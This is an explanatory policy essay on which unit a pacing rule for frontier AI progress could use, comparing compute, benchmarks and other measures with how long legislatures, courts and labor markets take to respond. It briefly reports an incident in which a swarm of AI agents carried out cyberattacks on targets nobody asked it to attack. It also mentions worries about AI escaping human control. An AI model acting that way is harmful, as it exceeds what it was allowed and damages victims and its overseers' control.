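# Choosing the unit in which to limit the pace of AI progress

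## What a pacing rule is and why it needs a unit

A pacing rule limits how much artificial intelligence (AI) may advance in a given time. It is meant to give laws, courts, labor markets and safety research a chance to keep up. The idea became prominent in American AI policy in the second half of 2026, after employees of the leading AI companies, and then the heads of some of those companies, asked for ways to slow the "frontier". The frontier is the most capable models at any moment and the work of building their successors.

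The worry behind pacing rules predates current AI models. Lawyers speak of the "pacing problem" when a technology and its use develop faster than legal and ethical oversight. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, illustrated the speed with adoption figures: Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half, and ChatGPT two months. One remedy is to make institutions faster. A pacing rule instead slows the technology, so whoever writes one has to know how long institutions take to respond. The institutional lag is the delay between a change in the world and an institution's working response to it. A convenient test case is a law that takes 36 months from proposal to taking effect. How far AI advances in that time, and how far a pacing rule would let it advance, depends on the rule's unit, which is the quantity used to measure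 progress.

A pacing rule differs from a pause, which sets the permitted rate of progress at zero. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." However, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a given level of capability arrive in a given jurisdiction, and counts a temporary pause as the simplest way to do it. The distinction still matters when drafting a law, because a pacing rule needs a line between permitted and forbidden work, as a pause does, but also needs a number for the permitted rate.

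A one-time threshold, such as a duty to report every model above a certain size, includes a number but no time period. Once a company has met the duty for one model, the threshold doesn't prevent it from releasing another ten times larger a month later. A safety standard has no time period either. It applies to a model's properties, such as how well it resists misuse, so a company able to meet the standard every week could release a new model every week. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns against confusing pacing with safety legislation, since a person can consistently want either one without the other. Someone who dislikes detailed safety requirements might favor pacing because slower progress gives defenders time to react and makes other interventions less necessary.

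A problem arises when a legislature asks for AI progress to be "half as fast", meaning half as many doublings a year. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that companies multiply their training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) by four each year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. The two gains multiply, so "effective compute", which counts both, grows twelvefold a year.

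| Rule | Growth of training compute per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Speed in effective compute, against no rule | Effective compute after a three-year law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4× | 12× | 100% | 1,728× |
| Half speed, in training compute | 2× | 6× | 72% | 216× |
| Half speed, in effective compute | 1.15× | 3.5× | 50% | 42× |
| Training compute frozen | 1× | 3× | 44% | 27× |

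If training compute were frozen for the whole 36 months, a regulator tracking only training compute would see no progress, even though effective compute rose 27-fold. The example is somewhat too pessimistic about the freeze, because researchers need compute to discover better methods and would probably find fewer of them. But the ambiguity doesn't depend on the exact figures. A rule of half speed allows training compute to double each year if the unit is training compute, but to grow by only about 15 percent a year if the unit is effective compute.

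### How companies make and use a model

A company builds and uses a large model in stages, and the possible units measure different stages. In pretraining, the model receives an enormous amount of text and other data, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that data well. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the program rewards good outputs. Inference is running the model to produce an answer. It also uses compute, and using more on a hard problem often gives a better answer. Deployment means putting the model to work, either for customers or inside the company, where it may help build the next model. Training compute measures what goes into pretraining and reinforcement learning, while prediction error measures the model at the end of pretraining. Tests of ability usually measure the finished model, with as much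 inference compute as the tester allows. Economic effects and most accidents appear only when the model is used. A company limited at one stage can therefore still make progress at others. If it may not improve its pretrained model, for example, it can put more effort into reinforcement learning or use more compute on each answer.

### The debate of 2026

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) began the public debate under the name "pacing". It appeared on July 28 with 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and the number later reached 1,171. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories reasoned that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control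 the results. They added that competitive pressure keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They wanted to pace "the frontier of automated AI development" but named no unit, which is reasonable in a request for someone to work out the means.

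Eight days later Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a first attempt at describing how to pace AI progress, with four options. The first is the temporary pause. The second sets minimum shares of a company's compute for certain uses, for example 70 percent for serving outside customers and 25 percent for safety research done in the open, which would leave 5 percent for everything else. The third restricts which models companies may use to automate AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth is a ceiling on risk, such as less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The proposal therefore included limits in shares of compute, in months and in probability, but gave no way to convert between them.

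Amodei's essay, published on Saturday, September 12 (date inferred from Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*), proposed slowing the rate at which companies improve the *capabilities* of their models. Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in what Amodei called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked it to attack. The plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. As part of the second step, Amodei asked for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" but didn't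 give a unit for that rate. Amodei was more definite about the time to be gained, arguing that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make AI systems safer.

The government's answer was a safety standard in the sense above. On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on each model's capabilities and behavior, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements and does not limit how fast a company with working controls may advance. Trump called it "morally binding",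 while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The companies' own proposals first included units on November 30. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that each step up would require safeguards first. The suggested measure was how well a model predicts text. The same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a pause and set out five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help build later ones. Lifland (2026) quotes it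 at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Within four months, the discussion had moved from requests for tools to proposals by two leading companies for limits in quantities that have no obvious relation to each other.

### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Leicht, who writes on AI policy, complained in mid-November that "no one knows what that means", and sorted the possible mechanisms into three types.

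Input limits slow AI by restricting the resources that go into developing it, above all compute. Inputs are easy to measure and easy to agree on. According to Leicht, Mark Zuckerberg made the approach popular by suggesting that Meta might move compute from research to inference. Leicht also thinks such limits are fairly easy to game. Another difficulty is that someone has to decide how much to cut an input such as compute, which requires estimating how much progress the cut would prevent. Lifland and colleagues accept this and would have the government measure frontier capabilities and adjust the compute shares accordingly, so their input limit still depends on a unit of progress.

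Safety gates are standards that a company must clear before it develops further. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, examines a common version, in which a company must argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development if outside auditors are unpersuaded. Westover objects that a gate at deployment does nothing to prevent earlier theft of research secrets, and that it waits until danger is close before slowing development. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so under commercial pressure the auditors would probably let development continue. Even a gate that worked perfectly would not set a particular pace. If companies cleared it quickly, there would be no slowdown, and the drafters of a three-year law would still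 not know what kind of AI they would face at the end.

Speed limits cap how much progress can happen in a given period. They need a unit of progress more than any other type of rule does, because without one there is nothing to enforce. They also address institutional lag most directly. Most of Leicht's examples of what goes wrong at high speed involve lag, such as a bill that takes longer to pass than a generation of models lasts, or quarterly reports to an overseer when too much can happen between reports. Leicht adds that an enforced speed limit would in effect ban runaway self-improvement, without anyone having to define it in law.

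Leicht recommends combining all three in sequence, and thinks this is urgent because American politicians will sooner or later want to slow AI. If no workable method is ready, Leicht expects them to use blunt ones, such as shutting down a company or banning new models outright. This forecast could be wrong, but it explains why someone who likes rapid progress might still want a good pacing rule ready.

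### The case against pacing

The main objection to limiting the pace of AI progress is competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead, but wanted the companies held accountable for what they build. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports both remarks, citing Reuters. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the same objection to Amodei's plan.

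Johnson was discussing a moratorium, which gives up more than a pacing rule, but the same concern applies because any American slowdown that China does not match narrows the gap. How much this matters depends on the unit used to measure the lead. The lead is short when measured in months of research, and a modest delay could use it up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, instead measures it in compute, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China, and concludes that the lead looks large enough to allow pacing. A country with more compute can run more AI researchers in parallel and more AI workers across the economy, and it keeps its chips even if research slows. The argument depends on export controls to preserve the ratio, a weakness Parrack discusses. Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese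 companies would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal.

Johnson's other point, about self-regulation, is harder to reconcile with the open letter. Senior scientists at the companies in question signed it, and it says that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone. They are well placed to know, though they might be mistaken.

Criticism also comes from the opposite direction. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and would rather pause AI research at once and negotiate an international slowdown with China. On this view, pacing is the fallback if the negotiations fail.

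### The candidate units

A legislature that does want a pacing rule has seven main candidates for its unit.

- Training compute counts the arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and a related rule could limit the share of a company's compute that goes to research.
- Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text before later training; its exponential is called perplexity, and for both a lower number is better.
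- Benchmark scores are results on fixed sets of test problems, and a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many of them into one number.
- The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent.
- Deployed economic impact is the change in output, work, wages or hiring that AI causes in actual use.
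- The incident rate is the number of harmful or nearly harmful AI events per unit of time or of use.
- Calendar time can itself be the unit, as in a waiting period that sets a minimum number of days between finishing a model and using it to build the next.

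## How long legislatures, courts and labor markets take, and what they respond to

Institutional lag has four stages. The first is noticing, which lasts from a change until someone with the power to act treats it as a problem, for example by introducing a bill or filing a lawsuit. The second is deciding, which ends with a law or a judgment. The third is implementing the decision, which includes writing technical standards, hiring inspectors and giving companies time to prepare. The fourth is taking effect, the remaining delay before people and companies behave differently. Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) divides the lags of economic policy in much the same way, but into three parts.

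Official timelines mostly cover deciding and implementing, because those stages leave dated documents. Nobody records the day a problem began, and few people go back to check when a law changed anyone's conduct. Most published durations therefore understate the full lag, sometimes by years.

### Legislatures

The European Union's AI Act has the longest documented history of any major AI law. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). This took 39 months, but almost none of the Act's duties applied immediately. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists February 2025 as the start date for bans on certain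 uses of AI and August 2025 for the rules on general-purpose models. The duties for most "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or migration, were due to start on August 2, 2026.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules did not take effect on August 2, 2026, as planned. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, and the European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. They missed their August 2025 deadline, and the Commission concluded that the rules could not start successfully without the standards. It proposed a postponement in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council gave its final approval on June 29, 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The change took legal force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus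 enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the old deadline.

The high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A stand-alone hiring tool will come under the main rules more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, and an AI component in a product more than seven years after. The stand-alone rules will start to apply 40 months after the act entered into force, about as long as the act took to get from proposal to entry into force. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that, in practice, enforcement can begin only once member states have set up the authorities responsible for it, so it may come later still.

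American states have moved faster, with narrower laws. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*, the bill was under deliberation from January 7, 2025, passed the legislature on September 13, was signed on September 29, and took effect on January 1, 2026, just under 12 months after deliberation began.

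That figure leaves out a failed first attempt. The same state senator, Scott Wiener, had introduced a more sweeping bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, which Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* treats as the real beginning. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then convened a group of experts to develop a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Counted from the introduction of SB 1047, California took 23 months. Any list of successful laws leaves out time spent on earlier failed attempts, as well as bills that never passed in any form.

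New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but took longer, with 21 months between its introduction and its effective date. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* records its introduction on March 27, 2025. Lawmakers approved it that June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the gap to New York's procedure, which gave the governor until the end of the year to act and let her negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature passes after the governor has signed the original bill. Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

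#### What moves legislators

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden shock that pushes a problem onto the agenda. American drug law is the textbook case. Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to strengthen federal control of medicines in 1933, and it made little headway for four years. In the autumn of 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. The deciding stage had lasted five years, and nearly all the progress came in the last nine months.

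The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the final Act has a chapter on such models. Some governments had already raised the subject, so the release probably sped up the change more than it caused it. Although the chapter was added late, it began to apply in August 2025, well before the duties for high-risk systems, which were in the original proposal.

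Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives an insider's account of how hard it was to interest US policymakers in AI before anything dramatic had happened. Amodei writes that to people who looked only at what AI could do at the time, it resembled a consumer app more than a technology that would reshape every area of policy. In this account, the evidence became undeniable with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed security experts, and many policymakers then became more willing to act. Amodei estimates that their first actions are still at least a year behind the technology. Amodei's company, Anthropic, lobbies for AI laws and built the model, so the account is not neutral, but it is one of the few attempts to quantify how long policymakers take to notice a change.

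Voters' complaints are the other trigger, and the November 2026 midterms show which ones reached politicians. The law firm WilmerHale (2026) found in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates in both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Voters can notice all of these without knowing about AI benchmarks. Democrats won control of Congress, and Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they stressed the need to regulate AI. But the news site Transformer (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI seemed to decide few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. Congress had still passed no general AI law by then, so the elections are evidence of what legislators notice but not yet of what they decide.

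### Courts

Among federal civil cases that went to trial in the year to June 30, 2026, the median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months, according to the U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile*. The median was 28.3 months in 2021 and has stayed between 33 and 36 months since. These figures exclude the trial itself and any appeal.

The wait for a federal civil trial depends on the kind of trial and the district. In the year to September 30, 2025, the median time from filing to trial was 37.0 months for jury trials and 28.6 months for trials before a judge alone, according to the U.S. Courts' *Time Intervals from Filing Date to Beginning Date for Completed Civil Trials*. The U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts* gives medians for the year to March 2026 of 30.7 months in the Northern District of California, home to several of the leading AI companies, and 40.8 months in the Southern District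 of New York, which covers Manhattan.

Hardly any federal civil cases get as far as trial. The U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* records that 1,462 of the 355,243 cases that ended in the year to September 2025, or about four in a thousand, ended during trial. The median for all cases was 15.6 months, which was unusually high because one district in Florida closed 148,428 old cases, most of them from mass litigation over military earplugs. In the year to June 2026, the median was 6.9 months. Most of these cases ended in a settlement, a dismissal or a ruling without trial, any of which may change what a company does. The 33.7 months is therefore a fair estimate for a disputed question that goes to trial, but too long for a typical lawsuit.

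In the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, most of the delay came before anyone sued. Anthropic began downloading pirated copies of books in early 2021, Judge William Alsup later found. Three authors sued in the Northern District of California more than three years later, on August 19, 2024. The delay was partly because outsiders could not see what was in the training data, and in the meantime Anthropic released three generations of its Claude models. On June 23, 2025, Alsup ruled that training models on the books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. On July 17 he allowed the case to go ahead as a class action, with a trial due in December. The parties filed a $1.5 billion settlement on September 5, and Alsup gave it preliminary approval on September 25, 13 months after the suit began.

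The journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued six AI companies over pirated books in the same court on December 22, 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reports. At that court's median pace, their trial would begin in July 2028.

#### Why courts wait for an injury

A legislature may act on a forecast, but American federal courts normally may not, because the Constitution limits them to actual "cases" and "controversies". In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must have suffered an injury that is concrete and either actual or imminent, that the defendant's conduct must have caused it, and that a ruling must be likely to remedy it. The usual justification is partly practical, since judges have no staff to investigate the world and rely on two opposed parties with something at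 stake to bring them evidence. It is also partly democratic, since general worries about the future belong to elected officials. A court therefore can't respond to a model's greater capability alone, and must wait for a person or company that the model has harmed, or is about to harm, to notice and sue.

A lawsuit filed on November 12, 2026 tests this requirement. Four nonprofit organizations asked the Superior Court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from developing their most advanced models. They object to five practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, and call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the harm they fear has not happened yet. If a court could act on that alone, courts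 would be less tied to past injuries than they appear to be.

Yet Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with events that had already happened. Its first paragraph recounts the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of July, then lists others involving a university library, an Australian health database, the Philadelphia police and Georgia's vote counts. The plaintiffs filed less than four months after the July attack. But none of the victims in that paragraph is a plaintiff, so the injury requirement could stop the case.

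The federal rule does not bind state courts, but California has its own. Since voters approved Proposition 64 in 2004, a private plaintiff under the state's Unfair Competition Law must have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The four groups may still meet that test. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organization can qualify if it spent its own resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, so long as the spending was separate from the lawsuit. The groups might argue that they diverted staff and money to the dangers of AI. No court had ruled on this by November 13. Even if a court accepts the argument, the groups' right to sue will rest on a loss they have already suffered, regardless of the size of the future danger.

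Public prosecutors can sue under the same statute without showing a financial loss. California's attorney general has done so against OpenAI over the July attack, in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. Prosecutors, too, have mostly acted after an incident or on a familiar kind of complaint.

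Plaintiffs can also ask for an order long before trial. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing models without outside guardrails. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the request. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. According to Bot Mutiny, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would resume only with more safeguards in place. The timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the pause, but it does mean that the median time to trial is a poor guide to how soon a lawsuit may have an effect.

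### Labor markets

Labor markets adjust without any central decision, as employers hire or stop hiring and workers change jobs, move, retrain or give up looking. They respond to changes in employers' demand for particular kinds of work. A new AI model has little direct effect until an employer uses it, although expectations can have an effect sooner, for instance when students avoid a subject because they think its jobs will disappear.

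The best-measured example of a large and rapid shock is Chinese import competition. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work. Some zones specialized in goods that China began to export in large quantities, such as furniture or toys, so the economists could compare more exposed zones with less exposed ones. Because American industries can also shrink for reasons of their own and draw in imports as a result, the economists predicted each zone's exposure from the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, which problems in American industries should not affect.

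The import shock stopped growing around 2010, but manufacturing employment, overall employment and income per person in the more exposed zones were still depressed in 2019, when the data end. Import competition lowered the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, which was 55 percent of the total decline in that share. About 86 percent of the lost jobs showed up as a fall in total employment, so few were offset by new work in other industries. Few people left these zones, and population fell measurably only among immigrants and among native-born adults aged 25 to 39.

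The same three economists and two coauthors later followed individual workers through the same period in *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025). The number of jobs in the exposed places more than recovered after 2010, but the share of the population in work stayed low. The manufacturing workers who had lost out played little part in the recovery, which came mostly from immigrants and people who had been too young to work when the shock arrived. Many of them took lower-paid service jobs.

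Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2020) offer a reason in *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*. In their model, an economy can adjust to a new technology in two ways. Existing workers can switch to the kind of work the technology favors, which is quick, or young people can learn different skills before they start working, which takes as long as one generation takes to replace another. The contribution of each depends on how well old skills transfer to the new work. They tested the model on the spread of broadband internet across German regions in the early 2000s. Where broadband arrived sooner, employment in occupations that rely on cognitive skills rose strongly among younger workers but not among older ones. Few older workers had switched, which implies a slow transition.

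New entrants replace only about 7.5 percent of the workforce in three years and half of it in 20, assuming that a working life lasts 40 years and every age group is the same size. AI may not follow the pattern of either study. It could affect occupations that are spread across the whole country, so that no single town suffers as the furniture towns did, but workers would then have fewer unaffected places to move to. Still, both studies suggest that full adjustment takes decades.

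### The three-year law

| Institution | What sets it in motion | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | A dramatic event, or complaints from voters | 12 months (SB 53), 21 months (RAISE Act) or 39 months (EU AI Act) from proposal to force; over six and a half years to the AI Act's main high-risk duties |
| Courts | An injury to someone entitled to sue, or a public prosecutor's decision to act | Median of 33.7 months from filing to trial in federal civil cases; most cases end much sooner, without a trial |
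| Labor markets | A change in employers' demand for particular kinds of work | Local losses still present nine years after the shock stopped growing; about a generation for a full adjustment |

The three-year law used as the test case for each unit takes about as long as the AI Act did (39 months) and as the median wait for a federal trial, and three times as long as SB 53 did. Three years is not an average of all AI laws, and a narrow state law could easily take less time. For a national law that imposes real duties, 36 months seems a reasonable guess, perhaps a generous one given what happened to the high-risk rules.

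The 36 months cover deciding on a law and implementing it, but not the time taken to notice the problem beforehand or any delay in the law taking effect afterward. The drafters know the AI systems that exist in month 0 and may learn more while they can still amend the text, but companies and regulators must apply the law to the systems of month 36.

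## What makes a unit of progress comparable with institutional speed

Legislatures, courts and labor markets respond to lost jobs, injuries and complaints, while a pacing rule limits something else, such as arithmetic operations or test scores. Drafters who want institutions to keep up with AI need to know what a given amount of the unit means and how much institutional change comes with it. Psychologists worked out much of the theory for the first question in the 1940s. The closest precedent for the second is economists' work on how central banks steer an economy that they observe with a delay and control only indirectly.

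### Which limits a scale can express

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to settle whether human sensations such as loudness can be measured. Its 19 members were still divided when they filed their final report in 1940. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, thought they were disagreeing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined it loosely, as assigning numbers to things by a consistent rule, and then classified scales by how far their numbers can be altered before the scale stops serving its purpose.

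On an ordinal scale, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, only the order of the numbers matters, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well. A legislature could use such a scale to forbid models that rank above today's best, but not to forbid gains of more than 10 points a year, because the size of a gain depends on which numbers were chosen. For example, squaring every score keeps the order the same, but 10-point gains from 50 to 60 and from 80 to 90 become gains of 1,100 and 1,700 points.

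On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. A limit of 10 points a year has a definite meaning on such a scale, and so does "half as many points as last year". A limit of one doubling a year does not, because whether a score has doubled depends on where the zero was put. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the reading, but the same warming in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 degrees, raises it by 36 percent.

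A ratio scale has a true zero, and the only arbitrary choice is the size of the unit. Training compute is measured on a ratio scale, because doubling it doubles the count whether one counts single operations or trillions of them.

| Type of scale | What one may do to the numbers | Examples | Most demanding limit it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Replace them with any others in the same order | Mineral hardness, rank on a leaderboard | No model that ranks above today's best |
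| Interval | Multiply by a constant and add a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit, calendar dates | No more than 10 points a year |
| Ratio | Multiply by a constant | Length, duration, training compute | No more than one doubling a year |

Measuring an input on a ratio scale does not give a ratio scale for ability. Anyone can check that one training run used twice as much compute as another, but that does not show that the resulting model is twice as capable. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) lists training time, energy use and parameter count as ratio scales, and leaderboard rank as ordinal. Its example of an interval scale is a hypothetical score from item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate test takers' ability and question difficulty together.

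Researchers dispute whether such scores form an interval scale, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) summarizes the debate. Some accept differences and even ratios between scores as meaningful. Others reply that any order-preserving change to the ability estimates produces an equally valid model, which would make the scores ordinal. The evidence that AI capability scales agree is also mostly about order. *Messier* (2026) derived ability scores from a large collection of agent tests and compared them with the Epoch Capabilities Index for 74 models. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. The comparison left out absolute values because the two scales use different benchmarks, but a limit in points depends on those values.

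One way to test whether ability scores form a ratio scale is to build the scale more than once, setting the difficulty of the problems differently each time. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) does this by using several language models in turn to set the difficulty. If its scores form a ratio scale, the versions should differ only by a constant factor, as temperatures in kelvin and rankine do. If they also differ by an offset, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, the scores don't form a ratio scale. The paper made this comparison for twelve language models, but only as a side check.

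Models may not even fall into a single order. Perrier points out that one model can beat another on some tasks and lose on others, in which case no single scale describes both fairly.

Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's rules. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people still apply the rules without addressing the criticisms made when they were first proposed. Stevens had conceded that researchers often learn something useful from averages that the rules forbid. Researchers can reasonably use such averages because a roughly right scale is good enough for their purposes. Using them in a legal limit is harder to justify, because a company over the limit has a strong incentive to propose an equally valid scale on which it is under.

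### Converting AI progress into institutional change

Suppose a rule limits some AI measure x, and institutions register a change y, such as the percentage of jobs that AI has altered enough for the workers to need retraining. If y depends on x, then y = g(x) for some function g. The slope of that function, g′(x), is the amount of y that one more unit of x adds. When x grows, y therefore grows g′(x) times as fast. If institutions can absorb at most c of y in a year, the growth of x multiplied by g′(x) must not exceed c, which gives the conversion:

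permitted growth of x per year = c / g′(x)

For example, suppose we count x in doublings and institutions can absorb 2 percentage points of affected jobs a year. Suppose also that a doubling of x affects 1 point of jobs now and will affect 4 points later, when AI can take over whole jobs instead of parts of them. These figures are invented, though 2 points a year is close to the rate at which new entrants replace the workforce. The permitted rate then falls from two doublings a year now to half a doubling a year later, because each doubling affects four times as many jobs while institutions absorb them at the same speed.

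The difference is already large over the 36 months of a three-year law. Suppose the first two doublings affect 1 point each, the next two affect 2 points each, and each later doubling affects 4.

| Year | Fixed limit: doublings | Fixed limit: jobs affected | Adjusted limit: doublings | Adjusted limit: jobs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 points | 2 | 2 points |
| 2 | 2 | 4 points | 1 | 2 points |
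| 3 | 2 | 8 points | 1 | 2 points |
| Total | 6 (64-fold) | 14 points | 4 (16-fold) | 6 points |

A limit fixed at two doublings a year looks right when the legislature debates it, but by the time the law takes effect, it allows more than twice as much progress as institutions can absorb. Fixing the limit at half a doubling from the start would avoid this, but would give up three quarters of the progress that institutions could have handled in the first year. The slope could also fall, for instance if the remaining jobs were mostly physical ones that the models can't do, and a fixed limit would then become too strict. A fixed limit fits only where g′ is steady, so anyone who writes one into law is implicitly forecasting g′.

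Each institution also has its own y and c. If courts could absorb 10 percent more AI cases a year and each doubling brought 20 percent more, courts could keep up with half a doubling a year. If labor markets could keep up with two, a rule meant to protect both would have to limit progress to half a doubling a year.

The only unit for which the slope is always steady is y itself. A law could limit the share of jobs affected by AI to 2 percent a year, and nobody would need to estimate g, but changes in y appear late.

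### What a delay hides

If x doubles every T months and its effects take L months to show, x doubles another L/T times before anyone sees them. For illustration, if x doubles every 4 months and its effects take 12 months to show, then by the time the jobs figures reach the level that triggers a response, x has doubled three more times and is eight times the value that produced those figures. A regulator who stopped all development that day would still have the effects of those three doublings to come. At 4 points of jobs per doubling, that is 12 points, which would take six years to adjust to at 2 points a year.

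If the response is a law that takes three years, the 12-month delay before anyone acts means the law takes effect 48 months after the AI systems that prompted it. That is 12 doublings, or a factor of 4,096, at one doubling every four months, compared with four doublings, or a factor of 16, at one doubling a year. A pacing rule would therefore also reduce the amount of progress hidden from view at any time.

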